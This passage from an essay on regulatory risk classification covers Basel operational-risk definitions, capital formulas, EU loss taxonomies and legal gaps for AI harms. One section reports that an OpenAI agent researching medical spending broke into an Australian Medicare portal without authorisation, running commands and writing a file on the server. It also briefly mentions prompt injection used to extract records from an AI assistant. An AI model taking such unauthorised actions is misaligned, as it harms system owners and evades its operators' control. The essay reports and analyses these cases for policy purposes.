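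Power's account, unlike difficulty of measurement, explains why banks that set aside their own capital for strategic risk rejected a regulatory charge for it. But his evidence comes mainly from official documents and practitioners' writing, so it shows who gained from the wording, not that anyone chose it for that purpose. The two explanations are also compatible, because losses that no one in particular can be held responsible for often go unrecorded, which makes them hard to measure.

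According to Power, Charles Goodhart suspected that the new charge was partly a disguised capital add-on, and thought the Committee should have said openly that it wanted extra capital to protect the financial system as a whole.

The way the Committee set the size of the charge gives his suspicion some support. In January 2001 it had too little loss data, so it started with a total of 20% of the minimum capital banks then had to hold and worked backwards to the percentages that would produce it. Power reports that one aim of a trial run in late 2002 was to keep total capital in the banking system broadly stable.

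The Committee could answer some of this criticism. The 20% was the average share of their own capital that a small sample of banks allocated to operational risk, and most banks in the 2000 survey put the share between 15% and 25%. The Committee openly discussed the shrinking cushion on the first page of its January 2001 paper, so it hid little. In September 2001 the working group proposed a lower charge, and the 20% eventually became 12%. The Committee also promised to revise its figures as better data arrived.

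Goodhart's argument explains the size of the charge better than it explains the definition. If the Committee had wanted only to top up capital, a formula like the European Commission's would have been enough. Seven event types and rules for forged documents are useful only if the Committee also wanted banks to record and compare their losses.

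## What did naming operational risk achieve?

Naming operational risk helped banks record their losses in a common form and made managing those losses a recognised job. It helped much less with setting capital, because banks can learn little from their records about the rare losses that could ruin them. The Basel Committee first let banks estimate these losses with their own models but later withdrew that permission. The capital charge now depends mainly on a bank's income.

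### Records, staff and a common vocabulary

In an early loss survey, the Basel Committee asked 30 banks in 11 countries to list their operational losses from 1998 to 2000 and sort each by cost, event type and line of business. According to American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk*, the banks reported losses of €2.6 billion, or about €29 million a year for the average bank.

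| Line of business | Share of loss events | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retail banking | 67.4% | 39.4% |
| Commercial banking | 13.2% | 22.9% |
| Trading and sales | Under 5% | 19.1% |

The average trading loss was therefore more than six times the average retail loss. Outside fraud accounted for 28.5% of retail banking events, and failures in execution, delivery and process management for 24.9%. The Committee's working group warned that the survey was too limited to support broad conclusions. Still, the table was possible only because the banks had sorted their losses in the same way.

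Researchers later learned more about operational losses from supervisors' records. *How to spot outliers* (Peysakhovich and Sieradzki, 2026) summarises several studies of large American banks. Berger and colleagues found in 2022 that operational losses increase the risk to the financial system as a whole, partly because several banks can suffer them at once. Curti and colleagues found that the largest banks lose more to operational failures per dollar of assets than smaller ones do. The Committee had left this systemic risk out of its definition, but data on operational losses proved useful for studying it.

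The new category also had its own staff. Power gives the example of the Royal Bank of Scotland, where a head of operational risk reported to the same director as the heads of credit and market risk. A weekly newsletter called *Operational Risk* began in 2000, and some people spoke of a new profession.

Much of this happened before the Committee adopted its definition in 2001. Power writes that operational risk hardly existed as a category for practitioners in the early 1990s, and that by the end of the decade they could talk of little else. Many banks still defined it by exclusion during those years. The name seems to have been enough to attract attention and create jobs, even when it meant only the risks left over from other categories. The positive definition mattered more for counting, because it let banks compare their records.

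It is much harder to tell whether banks now lose less. A bank that starts to record its losses carefully will report more of them, so a rising total may mean worse controls or better bookkeeping.

### The largest losses are the hardest to predict

A bank that processes millions of payments makes many small errors, and last year's total is a fair guide to next year's. Power observes that banks have the least data on rare, very large losses, where they need it most. Even a bank that has suffered such a loss may learn little from the figure, since loss records often leave out the cause. The bank has probably also tightened its controls in response, so the record describes the bank as it was before.

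Banks responded partly by recording what their existing systems could supply. Power reports some evidence that their databases held mostly small and medium-sized losses that were fairly frequent, because statistical models need plenty of data. Despite the famous stories of rogue traders, much of the daily work concerned card fraud and fines for mis-selling. This was not necessarily a mistake, since retail banking, where such losses are common, accounted for the largest share of the cost in the Committee's survey.

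The charge also gave departments a reason to hide losses. Charles Goodhart, whom Power quotes, worried that badly designed data collection might "increase the number of such events themselves". If a payments team conceals a near miss to protect its budget, nobody repairs the weakness, and the next error may cause a loss.

Rewarding banks for good controls was difficult too. According to Power, the Committee at first hesitated to score banks' internal controls because the scores might not be objective. A bank that paid for a second check on large transfers would therefore benefit only later, if its losses fell or if it qualified to use a more advanced method of calculating capital.

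The size of the charge was uncertain from the start. The Committee first proposed 20% of minimum capital, then cut the figure to 12%. For a bank with minimum capital of €1 billion, that would have reduced the charge from €200 million to €120 million, although the bank was just as exposed to fraud and computer failure. A figure firmly based on recorded losses would probably not have changed so much before any bank had to hold the capital.

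### Banks' own models, allowed and then withdrawn

Basel II offered three ways to calculate the charge. The two simpler ones applied fixed percentages to a bank's income. Under the third, the Advanced Measurement Approaches, a bank could use its own model if supervisors approved its controls. Power explains that the Committee wanted banks to move from the simple methods to the advanced one, and that banks had to use a more sophisticated method once they qualified for it.

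A typical model estimated how often each kind of loss occurred and how large it could be, then simulated many possible years. Basel II required enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. No bank had close to a thousand years of records, so the capital estimate depended heavily on assumptions about losses larger than any the bank had recorded. Two banks with identical records could choose different probability distributions for those losses and calculate very different amounts of capital.

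In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish banks' internal models for operational risk. *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) cites the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices. Banks' figures were hard to compare, and the differences had "eroded confidence in risk-weighted capital ratios". The final decision came in December 2017 as part of a wider reform. *Basel III* (2017) says one of the reform's main aims was to reduce excessive variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the Committee, including its American members, gave priority to limiting banks' use of internal models.

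GlobalCapital's *Just scrap operational risk*, an opinion article written after the 2016 proposal, argued instead that most banks' models had produced similar figures, because all were guesses made under the same rules, and that the figures were far too low for the losses that followed. The Committee had reviewed banks' actual models and results, so its account of how much the figures varied deserves more weight. But both complaints give reason to doubt the models, and estimates can vary widely and still be too low on average.

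The article mainly argues that nobody can measure operational risk. Bank of America paid enormous fines and settlements, mostly because of its $2.5 billion purchase of Countrywide, a mortgage lender. Banks had made hundreds of similar purchases without such consequences, and the author could not imagine a model that would have predicted this one. Past losses can also mislead. BNP Paribas had paid a multi-billion fine over business with Sudan, so it was probably more cautious about Sudan than other large banks were. The author thought regulators should drop the calculation and just ask for more capital, much as Goodhart had suggested in 2001.

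These examples are persuasive about giant fines but much less so about card fraud or payment errors, which happen often enough to be counted. Dropping the calculation would also remove one reason to keep records. The Committee left the definition of operational risk unchanged throughout the argument over models. Its critics objected to the measurement, and the definition worked equally well with a simpler formula.

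### Today's formula

The new method replaced all three earlier ones. Its starting point is the business indicator, which the BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019) describes as a stand-in for operational risk based on a bank's financial statements. The indicator combines three-year averages of interest, lease and dividend items, of fees and other operating items, and of financial gains and losses. It generally rises with the bank's size.

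Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the bank applies 12% to the first €1 billion of its business indicator, 15% to the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% to anything above that. (This 12% is a share of the indicator and has nothing to do with the earlier 12% of minimum capital.) The result is the indicator component. The bank then adjusts it for its past losses. For a bank with a business indicator of €2 billion and average losses of €36 million a year over ten years, the calculation has four steps:

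- The indicator component is 12% of €1 billion plus 15% of €1 billion, which is €270 million.
- The loss component is 15 times the average yearly losses, which is €540 million.
- The loss multiplier is ln(e − 1 + (540/270)^0.8), or about 1.24. Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718.
- The capital requirement is €270 million times 1.24, or about €335 million.

The logarithm makes the requirement rise more slowly than the losses. If the two components are equal, the multiplier is exactly 1.

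| Average yearly losses | Multiplier | Capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €18 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €72 million | 1.56 | €421 million |

A bank that fails the Committee's standards for loss data must disclose the failure publicly and cannot use a multiplier below 1. Its supervisor may also set the multiplier above 1. A bank with few losses therefore has a reason to keep records that meet the standards. For banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less, the multiplier is normally 1.

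National supervisors may also fix the multiplier at 1 for every bank. The bank in the example then needs €270 million regardless of its past losses. Countries have split over this choice, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* kept by ORX, an association through which banks share data on operational losses. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses, while the EU, Australia and the United Kingdom do not, though the British rules only start in January 2027.

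According to ORX, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, objected that the multiplier responds too weakly to very large losses and that one rare disaster is a poor guide to the next. It also objected that a ten-year-old loss counts as much as a recent one. Suppose the bank's only operational loss was a €360 million fine nine years ago. Its average yearly loss over the ten-year period is €36 million, so it needs €335 million in capital. When the fine drops out of that period, the requirement falls to €146 million, although the bank is no safer.

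Fixing the multiplier has a cost. Two banks with the same business indicator must hold the same capital even if one loses ten times as much to fraud, so the formula no longer has the sensitivity to losses that the Committee promised in 2016. But a manager who reports a loss no longer raises the bank's multiplier, which removes much of the incentive to hide it. (Losses can still have a small effect, because banks count them among the operating expenses that feed the business indicator.)

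The EU's rule, which has applied since January 2025, resembles the European Commission's 1999 proposal to base banks' capital charges on their size and income without defining operational risk. But banks with a business indicator of at least €750 million must now also compile data on their operational losses, even though the data do not set the multiplier in their capital charge. In the EU, the definition has become mainly a tool for counting losses and supervising banks.

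American regulators have moved in the same direction, but their rule is less settled. ORX records a September 2024 plan by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, to leave loss history out of the charge but require banks to describe loss events above $20,000. That plan is the latest American entry from ORX, which gives no confirmed starting date.

### Seven event types after twenty-five years

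The Basel Committee still uses the seven event types it adopted in 2001. None is devoted to cyber attacks, misconduct or suppliers. Hacking, aggressive sales and outsourcing appear only as examples under broader headings.

These risks fit the old scheme badly because the same kind of risk can cause losses under several event types. If criminals steal customer records from a bank, the loss is external fraud. If they disable a supplier's systems, the bank might record a business disruption or a failure in its relations with a vendor. The bank can classify each loss, but it cannot find the total cost of cyber attacks by adding up the losses under any one event type.

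The Committee met the same difficulty with climate change. In 2022 it explained that storm damage to buildings, a power cut that interrupts business, and a lawsuit over a misleading claim about a green investment may have the same root cause but belong to three event types. The Committee kept the seven types and suggested that banks mark climate-related losses in their databases, for example with a flag.

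The EU has turned this idea into a general method. In May 2026 it adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), which takes effect twenty days after its official publication. The regulation keeps the seven event types and divides them into 26 narrower categories. A bank must put each loss into the single most relevant category, then add every label that applies from a list of 15, which includes cyber attacks, misconduct, model risk and suppliers.

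Suppose thieves steal a bank's retail customer records by breaking into its cloud provider. The bank enters the loss once, as data theft, and labels it cyber, supplier and retail. It can then add up its cyber losses without counting any loss twice in the overall total.

Some of the Commission's categories are residual, although it says they should cover everything "without any residual category". One covers breaches of law "other than those specifically assigned" elsewhere, another covers "other external events", and a label for lines of business covers whatever the first three leave over. Each belongs to a larger class that has a positive definition, so a bank already knows that a loss is operational before it uses one of them. The Commission seems to have found that even a detailed list needs a place for unforeseen cases.

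The regulation also changes what some event types mean. The Committee's list puts all discrimination under employment, but the EU version includes only discrimination against employees there, so a loss from refusing loans to an ethnic minority would presumably count as mistreatment of clients. Basel's definition of internal fraud includes deliberately breaking company rules, but the EU's new description does not. The seven types have kept their names while some losses have moved between them, which makes it harder to compare figures across time and between countries.

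Under the regulation, banks must sort losses going back to 2016 into the seven types, but data on the narrower categories and the labels start only in 2025 and are voluntary or best-effort. This leaves little data for tracing European banks' cyber losses under the new scheme over a longer period. Banks can label older records only if they recorded enough detail at the time.

### Where a bank puts an AI failure

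Neither the Basel list nor the EU list has a type for AI. Basel's nearest examples are "model errors", under clients, products and business practices, and "model / system misoperation", under execution, delivery and process management. The EU regulation mentions AI once, in its category for faulty model design. If a model contains an AI system, an error due to that technology "could fall under the scope of model risk".

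The European scheme classifies losses from a flawed model separately from losses caused by misusing a sound one. If a bank's credit model contains a wrong formula, the loss falls under "clients, products and business practices". If the model is sound but the bank installs it incorrectly or uses it for the wrong purpose, the loss falls under "execution, delivery and process management". This distinction may be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If an assistant built on one gives bad mortgage advice, a bank could reasonably blame either the model or the decision to use it for mortgages.

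Other AI failures fall into other categories. An outage is a system failure, and a leak of confidential records may be a privacy breach. If an attacker uses hidden instructions to extract records from an AI assistant, as in the invented benefits office case, the loss would probably count as data theft. None of the EU's 15 labels is for AI. Some of these losses would carry the model risk label and others the cyber label, so a supervisor still could not calculate the total cost of AI failures to European banks.

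Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a similar division exists inside British financial firms. Model-risk specialists, data scientists and AI committees check whether a system is accurate and fair. Separate teams plan how to keep services running when something breaks, and the two groups rarely share a register. Shelby reports that about three quarters of British financial firms were using AI in late 2024, so the problem could be widespread. But he argues mainly from regulation and how firms are organised, and he does not count how many are divided this way.

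Shelby also describes a failure he calls silent degradation. A bank's credit model begins to receive applications from a new kind of customer. It processes each one on time, and every monitor shows that the service is working, but its decisions gradually get worse. A loss database would not help at this stage because nobody has noticed an event to record.

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki tested a simpler version of this problem. They planted errors in daily valuations of 183 credit trades from UBS, a Swiss bank, and checked whether six statistical methods could find them. Some of the errors were frozen values, where the system kept repeating an old figure. All six methods missed every frozen value, because an old figure looks normal on its own. A fixed rule that looked for repeated values caught them all. The test did not involve drift in AI models, which may be harder to catch, but it shows that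 a monitor that looks only for unusual numbers can miss an error.

Outside suppliers create another gap. Shelby warns that many firms depend on the same few providers of AI models, so one fault could affect all of them at once. Each bank records only its own losses and leaves out any damage the supplier pays for directly. A faulty model that harmed fifty banks could therefore produce fifty separate entries, or none if the supplier paid for all the damage. In the EU, the label for supplier losses would show that an outside firm was involved but would not identify it. Supervisors may find the connection through the separate incident reports that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires of financial firms.

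## Which harms from general-purpose AI fit no existing regulatory class?

A bank can put any AI failure somewhere in its loss records because it counts only the money it loses itself. Lawmakers have instead divided harms by kind, among privacy, security, discrimination, product safety and many other bodies of law. Two well-documented AI cases are an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government portal and the deaths of teenagers who used companion chatbots. Both fall at least partly under laws that already existed, but those laws fitted badly or no authority had to act. A catch-all category limited to harms that no named law covers would miss most cases of this sort.

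### Uncovered, divided and unattended harms

People who complain that a harm fits no legal class can mean three different things, and each needs a different repair.

A harm fits no existing regulatory class if no law deals with it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from earlier research, in which political messages that subtly manipulate voters could together change the result of an election without violating any one person's rights. Nobody would have a claim to bring, so lawmakers would need a new rule to stop such messages.

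A harm is divided if several laws each deal with part of it. Such harms are common in health care. AI in Australian health care comes under privacy law, consumer law, therapeutic goods law, the rules for health practitioners, and state and territory laws, according to *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a review on the website of the TGA, Australia's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Suppose an AI note-taker invents a drug allergy and then sends the notes to the wrong patient. A privacy regulator could look into the misdirected notes and a medical regulator into the invented allergy. If the two regulators cover everything between them, they need to share what they know, and a new law would add little.

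The review also suggested that economy-wide safeguards, such as the mandatory AI "guardrails" then under discussion, might help where gaps existed. The federal government dropped its plan for ten such guardrails the same year, according to the Australian news site Region (2026).

A harm is unattended if the law already covers the subject but no public body has the duty or the power to act. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, cannot legally require other organisations to tell it about data breaches that affect the credentials it issues, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. If a private clinic loses a file of Medicare numbers, privacy law may well apply, but the agency that could watch for misuse of those numbers may never hear of the loss. The federal auditor has recommended arrangements to fix this.

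*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Only one, the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk, concerns which harms the law should name. Most of the others are missing duties and powers, for instance to get access to a model, receive incident reports or halt a release, and these gaps leave harms unattended. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but it is not a regulator and relies on companies to cooperate. The list is weak evidence on how common uncovered harms are, because the MPs were asking how to supervise AI companies and so were likely to find missing powers.

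### What exclusion leaves over

If lawmakers create a category for every AI harm that privacy, security, discrimination and product-safety law don't cover, they will have to choose whether to classify whole events or each harm within an event.

Under a rule that sorts whole events, an event belongs in the catch-all category only if none of its harms falls under any of the four laws. One leaked name is enough to exclude it, because privacy law covers the leak. A harm that cuts across privacy and security law is therefore always excluded, yet harms of this kind are the usual reason for wanting a new category.

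A second consequence is that the category would tend to collect simple events and lose complicated ones, because adding a harm to an event can move it out of the category but never into it. Suppose, for illustration, that each harm an AI system causes has an 80% chance of falling under one of the four laws, and that the chances are independent. An event with one harm then has a 20% chance of ending up in the remainder. With two harms the chance is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%. Real harms are not independent, because a hacked system often leaks data as well, so the real chance would probably fall more slowly, but it could not rise.

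If lawmakers sort separate harms instead, the remainder of an event is the part of E that lies outside U. A harm outside U still counts when a privacy breach happens alongside it, but someone has to divide the event into parts.

The invented benefits office, where an AI assistant leaked health records and wrongly stopped some claimants' payments, shows how hard it can be to identify harms that fit no existing class. If lawmakers classify whole events, the leak puts everything under privacy law, including the twelve hospital admissions, and leaves the catch-all category empty. Basel's rule on root causes would probably treat the leak and the stopped payments as two events, but the category would still be empty because the stopped payments involve discrimination, which already has its own regulatory class.

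The harms can also be sorted separately. Suppose the 10,000 people whose records leaked are everyone on the office's books, and 1,000 of them belong to the ethnic group with the higher error rate. The assistant wrongly stopped payments to 9% of that group (90 people) and 3% of the other 9,000 (270 people). Discrimination law clearly does not help the 270. It may help all 90 in the group. But 30 of the 90 would have lost their payments even at the 3% rate, and nobody can tell which 30, so a court could also decide that discrimination accounts for only 60. The remainder is therefore either 270 or 300 people.

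The hospital admissions are harder to classify. If they follow the same proportions, three of the twelve patients belong to the group. Discrimination law might then cover two or three admissions, leaving nine or ten in the remainder. If product law covers injuries from faulty software, none are left. The Basel Committee had a similar problem with the loan secured by forged papers and solved it by deciding in advance which category took priority. A residual category for AI harms would need such a rule for every pair of laws that can apply to the same event.

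The 270 also fall outside only the four named laws. They can presumably appeal under ordinary welfare law, so adding that law to the list would remove them from the category without changing what happened to them.

| Kind of gap | Category of whole events | Category of separate harms |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered harm that happens alone | Includes it | Includes it |
| Uncovered part of a divided harm | Leaves it out | Includes it, once somebody has separated it from the rest |
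| Unattended harm | Leaves it out | Leaves it out |

Neither version reaches unattended harms, because a law already covers them.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that researchers use to look up health statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run its own commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file there.

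Privacy law fits this incident poorly. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the portal is largely non-sensitive and that people use it for aggregated data. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information, but also reports that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. The main evidence comes from OpenAI's own review, and the company has an interest in the breach appearing small. Even if the agents had read personal records, the Privacy Act's duty to protect those records rests on whoever holds them, which here would have been the victim, Services Australia.

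Computer crime law looks like a much closer fit. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an Australian law firm's analysis of similar breaches by OpenAI and Anthropic models, points to two offences in the Criminal Code: unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised modification of data. The agent appears to have done the first, and may have done something like the second by writing its test file. But prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access or modification, and Sparke Helmore thinks this could be difficult when a model acts on its own accord. Evidence in another country would be another obstacle. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer who spoke to Information Age, said an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot hold intent, so the prosecutor has to find the intent in the company or person that deployed it, which he expected to be very difficult.

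The published accounts mention no discrimination or physical injury. Product-safety law would fit poorly anyway, because the breach happened during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, and the company had not supplied the agent to a customer.

Whether this breach belongs in a residual category therefore depends on what "covered" means. The two offences concern unauthorised access to a computer, so a lawyer who sorts harms by subject would put the breach under security law and leave the residual category empty. A lawyer who asks whether anyone can be convicted might put it in the residual category. The Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked if OpenAI had escaped charges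 for that reason, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). A category whose boundary depends on an untried prosecution is of little use to an official who must decide on the day which agency should handle a breach.

The same case shows how a worse event can fall outside the category. If the agent had also copied one patient's file, privacy law would plainly have applied, and a category made up of whole events would have permanently excluded the entire breach.

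Much of what went wrong afterwards involved things being left unattended. OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August. They emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency noticed the message about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email.

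Afterwards the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that the government's procedures suited malicious cyber activity but were not designed for a novel incident like this one. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on. In effect, the breach was classed as a "cyber incident", and the people handling it treated it as an ordinary software flaw for longer than they should have. A residual category would have helped only if somebody had been ready to say that the breach did not belong in the "cyber incident" class, despite the close resemblance.

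OpenAI called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The description suits the company, because people blame a firm less for a danger nobody could foresee. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the remedy could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Both can be right, because the method of attack was old but the absence of a human attacker was new. That absence matters legally because computer crime law depends on the attacker.

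In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still treated established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. By 10 November, the government was planning an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for breaking mandatory safety rules or failing to report incidents quickly. PM&C had recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour (conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions). The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Such an offence would remove the need to find intent in a machine, and would mainly change who has to answer for the harm.

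### Chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

With companion chatbots, the harm is clear, and the dispute was about the chatbot itself. These chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in long conversations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after months of conversations with the service's characters. Garcia argued that the company had designed a defective product and failed to warn families about it.

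The case involved no security breach or discrimination. Privacy law may limit what a company does with a child's messages, but the suit centred on a different loss. Of the four, that left product law, and it was not obvious that a chatbot was a product.

American courts have been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate wild mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim because the printed book was a product but the ideas and information in it were not. Character Technologies similarly argued that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

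In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. In January 2026 the companies and the families agreed to settle this suit and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death.

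The case settled after an early ruling by one trial judge that no appeals court reviewed, so it established less law than its publicity suggests. A lawyer classifying the death in 2024 could reasonably have called it uncovered, and a year later could have called it partly covered. The line Conway drew also divides a single conversation, with a missing age check on one side and the character's last message on the other, although a family may have good reason to think that both contributed.

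Product liability also works mainly through lawsuits, after somebody has been hurt. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, more than a year and a half after Setzer's death. It ordered seven companies to hand over information about how they test and monitor the chatbots.

California then wrote a positive definition of companion chatbots. Under Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, they are chatbots that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Bots that only do customer service are exempt. Operators must maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and, where a reasonable person could be misled, tell users that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

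California's courts therefore don't have to decide whether a companion app is a product, at least for the duties in the new law. But it is unclear whether the law covers general assistants, because it defines a kind of product, and a general-purpose model can behave like that product without being labelled as one. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, which the company sells for general use, including homework and coding. A lawyer could argue that the law covers such an assistant because it can meet social needs, and some people use it that way, or that it doesn't because lawmakers had dedicated companion apps in mind.

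### A positive list of damage

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of defective software without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

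Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health"; damage to property, with exceptions such as property used only for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data that are not used professionally. Under Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The recital also leaves claims under other liability laws untouched, so a person whose records leak can still seek compensation under the EU's data protection rules.

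Applied to the benefits office, the list gives these results.

| Harm | Does it count as damage under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Twelve people in hospital | Yes, as personal injury |
| An anxiety disorder that a doctor diagnoses after the leak | Yes, as damage to psychological health |
| Ordinary distress about the leak | No |
| Money lost through a stopped payment | No, because it is pure economic loss |
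| A higher error rate for one ethnic group | No, because it is discrimination |

Claimants with an injury on the list would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although courts may presume these points in some technically complex cases.

A positive list works the opposite way from a remainder. If L is the list, the directive covers E ∩ L, the harms in the event that are also on the list. The hospital admissions stay covered despite the leak, and they would stay covered if the event caused a fifth or sixth kind of harm. Their coverage doesn't depend on first deciding how privacy law or discrimination law would treat the other harms.

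People whose only harm is unlisted can claim nothing under the directive. Someone who loses a payment and falls ill can claim for the injury and for losses that result from it, such as wages missed in hospital, but someone who loses the same payment, borrows from a sister and stays well has no claim. Most of the 270 people outside the ethnic group who wrongly lost their payments are in the second position, and discrimination law does not help them either. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made other claims easier to prove, including ones for discrimination or breach of privacy, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

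The directive would not have covered the Medicare breach, because nobody had put the agent on the market and copying statistics from a server is not among the types of damage listed in Article 6. Cases like Setzer's are harder to predict. Article 6 covers death, but under recital 13 information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A European court may therefore have to decide, much as Conway did, whether a family's complaint is about the software or the text it produced.

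### Harms without a victim or an event

Large, slow harms are the most likely to fall outside every law. Uuk and colleagues selected 86 of 1,781 documents and sorted the risks described in them into 13 categories, from loss of control over AI systems to harm to animals. Only discrimination closely matches one of the four named laws. Two other categories overlap with them: fundamental rights, which in Europe include privacy, and security, which here mostly means threats to nations such as cyber warfare.

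The other ten categories fall outside the four laws, but other laws cover some of their harms. Environmental law deals with pollution, labour and competition law deal with parts of the economic category, and treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. The remaining harms resemble the election example. Uuk and colleagues cite research on fake online content that lowers people's general trust without directly harming any individual. They also list lasting changes to cultural norms and human relationships that may be impossible to reverse.

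A residual category would formally include these harms but would probably have no practical effect on them. They tend to build up gradually and have many causes, so there is seldom an event to report, a victim to compensate or a single company to charge. The 13 categories summarise what academics have written, and Uuk and colleagues did not judge how plausible each risk is, so their list is not evidence that any of these harms has happened.

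A review of papers also can't show how often one real event causes several kinds of harm. Measuring that requires labelling actual incidents, and the result depends largely on the labelling method. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) faced this difficulty in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue of AI risks and measures against them. They put each item under one heading that seemed reasonable, but acknowledged that some items belong under several and that the headings overlap. They also warned readers not to treat the catalogue as complete.

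A register of AI incidents that allows only one heading per case would show no cross-cutting harms, however many there were. If it allowed several, as the EU now does for bank losses, it could count them. The share of cases under "other" is an even less reliable measure. If 30 of 100 incidents are under "other" and the editors move 10 of them to a new heading for companion chatbots, the share falls to 20% even though the incidents haven't changed.

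## How do today's AI rules treat risks they do not name?

The EU's AI Act has no category for harms that other laws don't cover, but it does have ways of dealing with risks it doesn't name. The maker of a high-risk system must look for any risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models can follow a Code of Practice, under which they check four named risks and search for others. The search is open-ended at first, but only risks that meet a narrow test count, and a large privacy leak probably wouldn't. When AI tools that undress people in photographs began to spread, lawmakers wrote a specific ban.

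### Named uses, open-ended harms

Most classes in the AI Act are lists of uses and products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the text as it has stood since July 2026. Article 5 now bans ten practices. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside assessor to check, or a safety component of one, or if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for welfare. Unless an Annex III system profiles people, its provider can take it out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task.

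The Act sets a general duty for high-risk systems rather than listing harms. Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and evaluate others that emerge once the system is in use. At the invented benefits office, this one duty would require the AI assistant's provider to consider the leaked health records, the unequal error rate and the patients who could not buy medicine. The provider would not have to work out which other law covers each harm. The duty covers only risks that better design or technical information could reasonably reduce.

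The Act's definition of a serious incident is similarly broad. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The twelve hospital admissions would be enough to make the event at the benefits office a serious incident, and the leak would not change that.

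Much of this does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III uses and to August 2028 for products. If the benefits office already has its assistant in service by then and does not significantly change it, the office and the provider have until August 2030 to comply.

For general-purpose models, the heaviest duties depend on "systemic risk". The term has a different meaning here than in banking, and Article 3(65) of the Act defines it in three parts:

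- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.
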